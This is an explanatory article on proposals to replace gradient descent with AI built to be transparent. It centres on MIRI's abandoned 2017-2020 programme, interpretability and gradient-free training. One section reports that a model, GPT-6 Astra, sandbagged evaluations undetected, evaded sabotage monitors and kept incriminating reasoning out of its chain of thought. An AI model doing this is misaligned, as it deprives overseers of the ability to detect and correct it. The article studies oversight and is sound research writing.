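# Transparent-by-design foundations for AI as an alternative to gradient descent

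## How gradient descent builds a system and why the result is hard to read

Transparent-by-design foundations are ways of building AI systems so that people can follow how a system works from its structure. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their builders intend, have proposed several as alternatives to gradient descent, the method behind nearly all capable AI systems today. Gradient descent repeatedly changes all of a system's adjustable numbers slightly, in the direction that most reduces its error. This works extremely well, but nobody, including the people who ran the process, can read the resulting numbers the way a programmer reads a program.

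In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but when a language model summarises a financial document, no programmer chose the words or wrote the rule that picks them. Amodei quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the network's broad design, the data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the network form during training.

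### One step, worked through

A very small case shows the whole procedure. Suppose the system is the formula y = wx, where x is the input, y is the output and w is the one adjustable number, or parameter (also called a weight in neural networks). The training data consist of a single example, in which an input of 2 should give an output of 6, so w should be 3. Gradient descent starts with some value, say w = 1, and improves it from there instead of solving the equation.

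At w = 1 the formula gives 2, which is 4 too low. To turn that miss into a score the designer picks a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is, with zero for a perfect fit. A common choice is the squared error, (wx − y)², which comes to (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss: how fast the loss changes as w goes up. For the squared error the slope is 2x(wx − y), so at this point it equals 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. A step therefore moves w against the gradient, by a distance that depends on a step size the designer has also chosen, in this case 0.05:

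new w = old w − step size × gradient = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The formula now gives 3.6 and the loss has fallen from 16 to 5.76. At w = 1.8 the gradient is −9.6, so the next step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Every step removes 40% of the remaining miss, so w approaches 3. The step size must be chosen with care, because at 0.25 the first step would overshoot to w = 5, where the loss is 16 again, and w would jump between 1 and 5 for ever.

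A large neural network goes through the same loop with billions of parameters. The gradient is now a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and a standard algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Each step then adjusts all the parameters at once. Because the dataset is too large to go through at every step, the computer estimates the gradient from a small random batch. For a language model in its main phase of training, the loss measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of text.

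Some guarantees that hold for the small model are lost at this size. The loss of y = wx is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and a little calculus is enough to prove that small enough steps will reach it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that such proofs exist for linear models in general, but that nobody can guarantee beforehand that training a deep network will succeed on a new problem. Developers have since become better at forecasting. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less, according to a passage from its report quoted in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). But such forecasts don't show how the network will achieve that performance.

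The parameters also lose their individual meanings. In y = wx, w is the amount of output per unit of input, but a single weight among the billions in a language model rarely has a meaning like that.

### Why the parts do not come out separate

Gradient descent optimizes performance, and nothing in it requires a system whose parts have separate jobs that a person could name. Suppose we split w in the example into two numbers, so that the formula becomes y = (a + b)x. The loss now depends only on the sum of a and b. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, it ends at a = 2 and b = 1. If it starts from a = −40 and b = 41, it ends at a = −39 and b = 42. Both results fit the data perfectly, but there is no good way to say what job a does in the second, since its value depends mostly on where training started. A programmer would have deleted one of the two numbers as redundant, but gradient descent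 keeps both because deleting one would not lower the loss.

Real networks also become tangled because tangling improves their performance. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside language models, Amodei reports, they found a few neurons (the network's basic units) that each stood for one word or concept, while the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of many. Researchers call this superposition. A network that spreads its concepts over shared neurons can represent more concepts than it has neurons, and so it can learn more. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) similarly reports that each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, and that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. A method that forbids tangling therefore has to lose some performance or make up for it in another way.

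Interpretability research tries to work out, usually after training, what the internal parts of a model represent and do. It has made real progress, though Amodei thought in 2025 that the 30 million or so concepts his company had located in one mid-sized model were a small fraction of those present. A transparent system, in the sense relevant to the proposals that follow, would need much less of this separate decoding, or none, because people could follow its workings from the way it is put together.

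### Procedure, language and product

"Transparent" can describe the search procedure that finds a system, the language used to express candidate systems, or the finished system. A proposal can make one of these transparent but not the others.

Gradient descent's update rule fits on one line, and a student can carry it out by hand, but the results can be hard to predict. Lipton reserves the term "algorithmic transparency" for learning methods whose behaviour people can vouch for in advance, which includes linear regression but not deep learning.

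A neural network multiplies numbers, adds them up and passes the total through a fixed function. Each operation is clear, but the numbers don't come with descriptions of what they represent. The parts of some other models are easier to describe. In a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, a single node might stand for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is above 150. Lipton calls a model decomposable when every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of this kind. He also warns against relying too heavily on this property. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immune systems, so a reader who knows what the weight represents could still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

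Lipton's strictest standard for a finished model is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Whether a model meets this standard depends more on its size than on the language it is written in. A very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and Lipton concludes that none of the kinds of model traditionally called interpretable is inherently so. Switching from weights to code is therefore not enough to make AI readable, because no one could step through ten million lines in reasonable time, however clear they were.

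The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests these properties, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The nesting no longer holds if algorithmic transparency refers to the search that produced the model. A ten-line program is just as easy to check whether a person, a random search or an inscrutable neural network produced it. This means an opaque process can do the search while people read only its output, an arrangement that several of the proposals depend on.

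Gradient descent on a large network sits at the opposite corner, with a simple procedure and an opaque product.

### The written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra

Developers have been able to work around this opacity in part. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can monitor that text for signs of trouble without reading the model's weights. However, the text is closer to the model's own account of its reasoning than to a description of the mechanism that produced the answer. Lipton makes the same distinction about people, who can explain their decisions in words although their brains are as much a black box as any network.

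OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Because these findings come largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade, they are evidence that monitoring is less reliable for Astra, not that Astra behaves worse. In OpenAI's overall evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

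Some outside researchers worry more about what comes after Astra. The model uses a looped Transformer, which runs data through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between one written word and the next. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) recounts that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned in steps that no human could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that others might go further even if OpenAI does not.

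### The evolution analogy

Opacity would matter less if training for a target reliably produced a system that pursued that target. The search for alternatives to gradient descent grew out of doubt that it does. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, explained this doubt in a 2018 research update written with colleagues. Evolution selected genomes only for spreading genes into the next generation, but those genomes came to code for brains that pursued targets that "merely correlated with genetic fitness", which is why people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that a very large amount of gradient descent could likewise produce a highly capable system whose internal targets differ from those its trainers intended.

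*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the worry more precise by defining an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle is not an optimiser, but the person who designed it was. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings. The network it produces may also be one, and if so, its objective is whatever happened to perform well in training.

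In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to find its way through mazes where every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. The training scores could not distinguish the two, but someone able to read the agent's workings might have seen which objective it had learned, which is why opacity matters for alignment. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its outward behaviour.

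The appeal to evolution is a contested argument by analogy. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that natural selection could adjust only the genome, which contains nothing of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They run an AI company and have a stake in the answer, but their objection does not depend on who makes it. They think human learning is the closer parallel, since a child raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too. Pope adds that each person learns afresh from birth, through something like 1.2 billion brain updates in twenty years, so ancient and modern humans are separate training runs rather than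 the same people placed in a new environment. He concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls that quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent.

The critics seem to have shown that evolution is a poor guide to how often training will miss its target, or by how far. But they have not ruled out a miss, since the maze example does not involve a genome. Unlike evolution, developers can add blue doors to the training set, but only if someone realises that colour might be the problem.

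Soares expected that advanced systems built on the principles of 2018 would be "too opaque to align in practice". MIRI therefore looked for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and "alignable". This meant new choices about what candidate systems consist of, how a search varies them and how it scores them. MIRI never formally defined "alignable", but a fair reading is that builders can reliably direct what the system pursues. Symbolic AI already offered readable parts, because it builds systems from explicit symbols and rules. Soares ruled out a return to its classic form, known as "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, in which people write the rules by hand. He wanted parts of cognition that would be "very transparent as cognition, without being GOFAI".

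## MIRI's search for new foundations, 2017 to 2020

Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, began work on a forerunner of this programme around 2015. The later programme drew on her ideas and on those of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside agent foundations, its older mathematical work on how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. Soares described the programme more fully in an update in November 2018. It is the most explicit attempt so far to replace gradient descent for the sake of alignment, but it is hard to assess because MIRI kept the technical details private and gave up on most of the work in 2020.

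### What the new foundations had to do

Alongside the new foundations for optimisation, Soares wanted parts of cognition that would be transparent without being GOFAI or cut off from subsymbolic cognition. Subsymbolic cognition is processing below the level of explicit concepts, as when people recognise a face but can't state the rule they used. MIRI would also run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment, though Soares did not name the problems.

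He said the new foundations had to be broadly applicable in the same way as gradient descent, and for some of the same reasons, but with much better alignment properties. They did not have to beat machine learning on computing cost, speed of development or ease of deployment.

Making a transparent optimiser broadly applicable is the hard part. Anyone can follow the route-finding algorithm in a satnav, but it searches only for routes on a map that people have already drawn. Gradient descent can use the same procedure to train networks to find their way through a maze, translate French or label photographs. Soares wanted a similarly broad method whose products people could still understand and direct. He acknowledged that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he thought MIRI's own avenues had a chance, for reasons he did not publish.

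The concession on efficiency is of limited help, because a method that needed a thousand times as much computation as gradient descent would meet the 2018 specification, but hardly anyone would build with it. Soares seems to have had a limit in mind, since in 2020 he described the goal as "pragmatically-feasible" foundations, but he never gave a figure for how much efficiency he would give up for alignment.

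In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a LessWrong post that linked to the update, John Maxwell objected that MIRI used "optimisation" for two different things. In machine learning, the word usually means finding the highest or lowest point of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent that acts on the world to bring about what it prefers. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that their algorithms were often quite different. The objection matters for the specification because gradient descent is optimisation in the mathematical sense, while the worry about hidden targets concerns agents. A readable replacement for the training procedure could still produce an agent that nobody could read. The search for transparent parts of cognition suggests that MIRI also cared about the finished system, but Soares did not say how MIRI would combine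 the two efforts.

### Haskell, types and what MIRI withheld

MIRI's researchers built software to test their intuitions, and tools to repeat such tests quickly. According to Soares, all the new lines of work relied on high-level theoretical abstractions to make it possible to reason coherently about the systems. In practice, staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and often thought about it in terms of type theory.

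A type is a statement about what a piece of code accepts and what it returns. In an ordinary type system, the type of a function that joins two lists might state that it takes two lists of numbers and returns a list of numbers, and the computer will reject a version that returns a word. A dependent type can also include values, so the programmer can state that a list of m numbers and a list of n numbers produce a list of exactly m + n. The computer then rejects any version that might drop an item, so people can rely on the length of the result without reading the function's code. The check covers only what the programmer stated, though, so a function that scrambled the order of the numbers would still pass.

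MIRI did not explain how types served the search for new foundations, but their clear attraction is that they let people know something about a program's behaviour for certain without tracing every step. Soares told prospective recruits that they would be able to see plainly whether their code had passed the type checker or a proof had gone through. However, nobody knows how to write "pursues what its builders intend" as a type.

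MIRI's hiring was consistent with this account. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported three new research staff, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. A year later, MIRI (2019) sought programmers with experience of functional programming and dependent types. Kmett aimed to create programming languages that were both highly reliable and highly efficient, a goal Soares considered very ambitious.

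MIRI disclosed almost nothing else. It published no algorithm, test problem, or description of what candidate systems consisted of. One engineer on the undisclosed research would say only that he thought about various kinds of mathematics and implemented things related to them. Years later, an alignment researcher outside MIRI could say little more about the agenda than that it had involved Haskell programmers.

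The one hint of a result came while Soares was working mainly on the new lines of research. He found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI could justifiably trust a successor that reasons as it does, so that safety properties carry over from each version to the next. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI's review of 2018 still listed it as forthcoming. No technical account of the wider programme appears to have been published since.

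### Deconfusion

MIRI's goal was "deconfusion", which Soares defined as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI did not judge the work by what its software could do. Soares's example of deconfusion was infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, it seems that we could subtract infinity from both sides and get 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to this. Georg Cantor and others later resolved it by defining two infinite collections as the same size if their members pair off one to one. Adding eight items to the whole numbers leaves a collection that still pairs off with the whole numbers, and nothing in the definition allows the subtraction. A student without Cantor's talent can now learn this in an afternoon.

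Soares thought that "optimisation" and "aiming" were as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. In his example, the game-playing systems Deep Blue and AlphaGo reason only about a board, so there is little reason to fear that they will take over the world, however much computing power they have. Some alignment problems seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer with muddled ideas about a forest full of spirits is reasoning about the real world, and a chess program is not, although the program's model of its board is far more accurate. Soares could not state the difference precisely, and he doubted that anyone could reliably aim a powerful optimiser while such basic terms remained unclear.

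MIRI's model of a successful result was logical induction, its method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Machine learning researchers do not use it, and Soares said it was not meant for them. He was pleased that it provided a theory of how to do this in principle, which nobody could have written down a few years earlier.

By the same standard, he could accept the new algorithms' limits. They "are not going to sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon", he wrote, and he expected most outsiders to find the work of academic interest only. He also admitted that the evidence for progress came mostly from abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations. This is a weakness because people can feel less confused and still be wrong, and without demonstrations it is hard for anyone, including the researchers,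 to tell.

Sorting cat pictures may also be a more relevant test than Soares allowed. Another reader of Bensinger's post, Charlie Steiner, thought that any model able to recognise cats would be "pretty darn complicated" and doubted that any choice of building blocks could prevent it. If he is right, the complexity comes from the task itself, and any method as broadly applicable as gradient descent would face that complexity when applied to photographs. Steiner did suggest one possible solution, forcing the model to reuse units about the size of a human thought, with few connections between them.

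### Dewey's doubts about the earlier theory

In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's main funders, questioned whether theoretical work on "highly reliable agent design" would ever be applied to real systems. This is the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete and principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. MIRI had not yet described its new programme publicly, so his criticism applies to it only indirectly.

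Dewey accepted that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or fix one. The closest was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired them, but it did not seem to have been applicable to any real system. He worried that practical versions of MIRI's theories would need too much computing power or would lose their good properties when approximated. He also noted that few AI researchers supported the work. He put the chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI, if it matured, at about 20%. He lowered this to 10% because he thought that training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve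 of would probably leave little for the theory to add.

Even so, Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size and favoured some continued support, partly because hardly anyone else would fund such research. He also conceded that experts can overlook good work for social reasons, and believed philosophers had done this with MIRI's decision theory.

Soares replied that basic theory helps engineers see which tools fit a problem and whether they are making progress, as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had done. He worried about decisions that look small at the time and do damage for decades. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs or provably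 safe. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had.

Some of Dewey's criticism also applies to the later programme. In 2018 Soares told readers that if logical induction did not excite them, the new work probably would not either. Dewey's doubt that MIRI's concepts could describe systems like neural networks is less directly relevant, because MIRI now meant to build an alternative to them. The equivalent question was whether anyone would use that alternative. The outcome so far supports Dewey's scepticism, since nearly all capable systems still come from gradient descent.

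### Interval arithmetic and the case for secrecy

In 2018 MIRI also made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so that most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. It did this partly because it feared that better theory might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. Soares used two analogies to explain why he could not tell in advance whether the theory would have this effect.

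Interval arithmetic was his example of a harmless discovery. Suppose a computer keeps three decimal places. Ordinary arithmetic gives 1.414 as the square root of 2, and squaring that gives 1.999, with no indication of how far off it is. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through the calculation, always rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. It places the root between 1.414 and 1.415 and the square between 1.999 and 2.003, so the true answer, 2, has to lie inside. The method takes at least twice as much computation. People adopt it for the guarantee, and discovering it doesn't risk speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks run on. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, it should publish them as widely as possible.

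Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, even though probability theory cannot sort cat pictures by itself and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. This precedent was worrying because a good theory of alignable optimisation might likewise lead to advances in capability five or ten years later, along paths that its discoverers did not foresee. Soares regarded this as a reason for caution and possibly very long delays.

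He gave other reasons besides danger. Writing papers takes time, and outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas. Researchers had also begun to shy away from insights that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to share nothing. The policy had exceptions. A new researcher reported in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that MIRI had agreed to exempt his agenda, and a commenter on the post argued that work everyone involved thought should obviously be public needed no bureaucracy.

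Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and researchers elsewhere would miss out on its insights. Kmett, who was at MIRI, wrote that some of what he wanted to do did not work in private because he needed much more outside feedback, so he worked mostly "around the edges" of MIRI's projects and occasionally helped with the private work. A doctoral student who commented on Bensinger's post as TurnTrout wrote that he could understand the policy but did not want to spend his dissertation rediscovering what MIRI already knew about "some new optimization paradigm".

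Most of these reasons for secrecy, such as protecting researchers from distraction and letting them think freely, apply only while the work is going on. The reasons that remain afterwards are the risk that publishing would advance AI capabilities and the effort of writing up the results. MIRI has not said publicly which of these explains its continued silence about this programme.

### From steady progress to "largely failed"

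In 2018 Soares reported that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, and that some hoped it would lead to ways to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems, at least for AI that performs limited tasks. In its review of that year, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" but much slower than it would have liked, and blamed the slow pace partly on the usual difficulties of developing software.

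MIRI's December 2019 fundraising post was more mixed in tone. Soares said that he felt a little less confused each week. A typical advance, he said, was to notice that three apparently unrelated problems all called for order theory (the mathematics of relations such as "less than" and "contained in"), and then to find that separate pieces of the framework were the same. He had hoped that such advances would lead to exciting results on the central obstacles, and was disappointed that so much time had gone into repairing his own frameworks instead. He still expected those results "reasonably soon".

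In December 2020, MIRI announced that its attempt to find alignable foundations had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). Soares explained that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the work to keep their main efforts there. He did not know why it had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the domain might have been too difficult, or the underlying theory might have been flawed.

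Lack of money does not seem to have been the main problem. MIRI budgeted $2.1 million for 2017 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. These figures cover the whole organisation, and the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of the city during the pandemic. The research team had grown to about 20 people, though not all of them worked on the new foundations.

The decision rested partly on Soares's expectation that somebody might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work, before a slow research programme could finish. He argued that if alignment research is going too slowly to be ready in time, researchers do better to drop it and look for something with a real chance of putting the first AGI systems on alignable foundations. This argument depends on how soon AGI will come and how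 hard alignment is. Someone who saw the same rate of progress but expected AGI in fifty years could reasonably have carried on.

The staff drew different conclusions. Some left MIRI because its plans no longer suited their skills, some moved on to other experiments, and some tried to rescue the 2017 research. Many, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory and thought correcting mistakes in their approach might save it. MIRI continued to support the work on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

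### How much the failure counts against other attempts

Soares's three possible causes have different implications for anyone trying again. If MIRI carried out a sound plan badly, another team could succeed with much the same ideas. If the domain was the obstacle, the next team would need much more time. If the theory was flawed, it would have to be abandoned, but other approaches, such as a search over readable programs, might be unaffected. Outsiders cannot tell which cause was responsible because they have no code, milestones or abandoned attempts to examine.

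Later accounts by staff provide only a little evidence about the 2017 programme. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* concerns a different project under Soares. The team talked with him for four hours a day during roughly one week in six, which the account describes as bad for feedback. It also reports a lack of concrete problems to work on. If the 2017 programme ran similarly, poor execution becomes a more likely explanation, but the account does not show that it did.

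The verdict is believable because MIRI had told donors that it was on a productive track and had nothing obvious to gain by announcing the opposite. But the verdict reflects only two people's hope, and leaders can lose confidence in a hard project even when the idea behind it is good.

A rough calculation illustrates how much the lack of early success counts against the theory. Suppose that before 2017 we thought the theory equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a sound theory had a 20% chance of producing a convincing success within four years, while an unsound one had none. Failure should then lower our confidence in the theory from 50% to about 44%. If a sound theory had a 70% chance of early success, the same failure should lower our confidence to about 23%. These figures are invented, but the result depends mostly on which chance we assume, and the published record gives no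 good way to choose.

Because of this secrecy, other researchers could not learn from the programme's mistakes, and a new team might spend years on an idea that MIRI had already tried and dropped. Soares did not list this drawback in 2018.

### MIRI's position now

In 2023, MIRI shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication, partly because it had lost confidence that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and partly because policymakers and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. At the end of the following year, MIRI (2024) stated that alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend work on the most advanced AI. It still supports some alignment research.

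Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book describes modern AI as grown rather than crafted, so their objection to gradient descent is much the same as it was in 2018. Their remedy, however, has changed. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, both think people should not attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of cognitive ability. They would rather researchers first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

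## What gradient descent supplies that a replacement must match

MIRI wanted foundations as broadly applicable as gradient descent, but it was willing to accept lower computational efficiency. Few other developers could accept that, because gradient descent gets a very large amount of information from each run of a model. A replacement has to come close to it in both efficiency and range, or offer something valuable enough to make up for the difference.

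### The cheap gradient principle

The obvious way to find the slope of the loss for each of n parameters is called finite differences. A developer runs the model once, then raises each parameter slightly on its own and reruns the model to see how much the loss changes. This takes n + 1 evaluations. At one second per evaluation, a single training step for a model with a billion parameters would take nearly 32 years. The slopes would also be slightly wrong, because rounding errors swamp the effect of a very small change, and the curve of the loss distorts the estimate from a larger one.

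Backpropagation computes all n slopes at once, without that approximation, using a small constant multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation. Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle. Backpropagation goes backwards through the calculation and reuses the intermediate results. For example, to multiply four parameters with values 2, 3, 5 and 7, the computer works out 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 5 = 30, then 30 × 7 = 210. The last step multiplied 30 by 7, so the result rises by 30 for each unit added to the last parameter and by 7 for each unit added to the running total of 30. That total came from 6 × 5, so the slope for the third parameter is 7 × 6 = 42, and the slope for the earlier total of 6 is 7 × 5 = 35. The 6 came from 2 × 3, so the slopes for the first two parameters are 35 × 3 = 105 and 35 × 2 = 70.

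The backward pass does two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so computing the gradient takes about three times as many multiplications as computing the function alone. For a product of a thousand parameters, that is about 3,000 multiplications, while finite differences would need about a million.

The exact constant depends on which operations one counts. Baur and Strassen proved a bound of 3 in 1983, but they counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a fixed constant. In *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues warn against applying Baur and Strassen's bound to a count of all operations. For that count, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a guaranteed limit of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, both from a textbook by Griewank and Walther. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026)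 puts the usual figure at 4 to 5 evaluations. On any of these figures, the ratio of the computation needed for the gradient to that needed to run the model does not grow with the number of parameters.

Several people discovered the principle independently. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Philip Wolfe, who published it in 1982, and Gasnikov and colleagues describe a general proof by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky in 1984. Gasnikov and colleagues also explain why the first derivative is so efficient to compute. Evaluating the loss once yields one number, while computing the gradient yields n numbers, one per parameter, for a few times as much computation. Second derivatives, which describe how each slope changes as each parameter changes, would provide n² numbers, but the computation they require grows with n and quickly becomes impractical.

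The principle has two limits that matter for alternatives. Backpropagation uses a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. It also requires a calculation made of steps whose slopes are quick to compute. If the score comes from a physical measurement or a separate piece of software, there is no chain of steps to go back through.

### Why it is harder to improve a program

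A gradient is useful because parameters vary continuously. Wherever the loss is smooth and its slope is not zero, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Some small change to the parameters will therefore nearly always make even a very bad network slightly better, so training can start from random parameter values.

Gradient descent uses information about which small changes to a model will reduce its error, and programs rarely offer such information. Suppose the right program is 2x + 3, and the tests are that an input of 1 should give 5 and an input of 2 should give 7. The program 2x − 3 is wrong by one symbol, but it gives −1 and 1 and fails both tests, as a random program would. A search that uses only pass-or-fail results has no reason to prefer one to the other. Scoring programs by the size of their errors may also mislead the search. The program x + 4 gives 5 and 6,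 which is almost correct, but it needs two changes to become the right program, while 2x − 3 needs only one.

A search over programs can't try something halfway between a plus sign and a minus sign, so it has to make discrete changes and test each one. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length.

### One procedure for many tasks

Developers have used gradient descent, with different data, losses and architectures, to train networks that write text, generate images, judge positions in Go and predict the shapes of proteins. They did not need to work out the rules of grammar or protein folding first. A replacement that needed a new set of hand-made concepts for every subject would lose most of this advantage.

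Larger budgets also bring fairly predictable improvements. As developers increase a language model's parameters, data and computing power together, its loss falls along a smooth curve close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss. Such curves helped OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. They are less reliable for particular skills, but they give a company some idea of what an expensive training run will achieve before it pays for one. The inventors of a new foundation would have to show a similar curve, not just a few successes on toy problems.

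### What the Bitter Lesson favours

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton, against attempts to design AI by hand. Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. During a typical project, researchers have a roughly fixed amount of it, so they try to improve their systems by building in human knowledge of the subject. Slightly later, far more computing becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes those systems.

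Sutton's argument is about computation and does not single out gradient descent. One of his examples is the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using "massive, deep search" through possible moves. Michael Nielsen, in his notes on Sutton's essay, names search and learning as the main methods that Sutton expects to win. A search over readable programs could also qualify if it kept improving with more computing power. Gradient descent has the best record of such improvement so far, but Sutton gives no reason why that must remain true.

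The lesson counts more heavily against the hand-written rules of classic symbolic AI. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, and that developers should build in only methods for discovering this complexity, not simple ideas about things such as space or objects. This is awkward for anyone who wants transparent cognition, because if he is right, even a search over programs would produce something very complicated whenever it succeeded at a hard task. But his evidence concerns which methods performed best, so it cannot settle whether a somewhat weaker system that people understand would be better to have.

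### Training language models without gradients

Evolution strategies (ES) are the most developed attempt to train large networks without backpropagation. An ES algorithm makes copies of a model and adds slightly different random noise to all the parameters of each copy. It runs each copy on a task and scores the result. Then it moves the original parameters towards the noise that did better than average and away from the noise that did worse. In the earlier example of y = wx, where w starts at 1 and should be 3, a copy with w = 1.1 has a loss of 14.44 and a copy with w = 0.9 has a loss of 17.64, so the algorithm raises w without having to calculate the slope of the loss.

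Until recently, few researchers thought evolution strategies (ES) could work for billions of parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested ES on seven pretrained language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely, raised it by about 21 points.

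Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and added three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases, though usually by no more than about 4 points. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown, with very different results:

| Model | Study | ES accuracy (%) | Best GRPO accuracy (%) |
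|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

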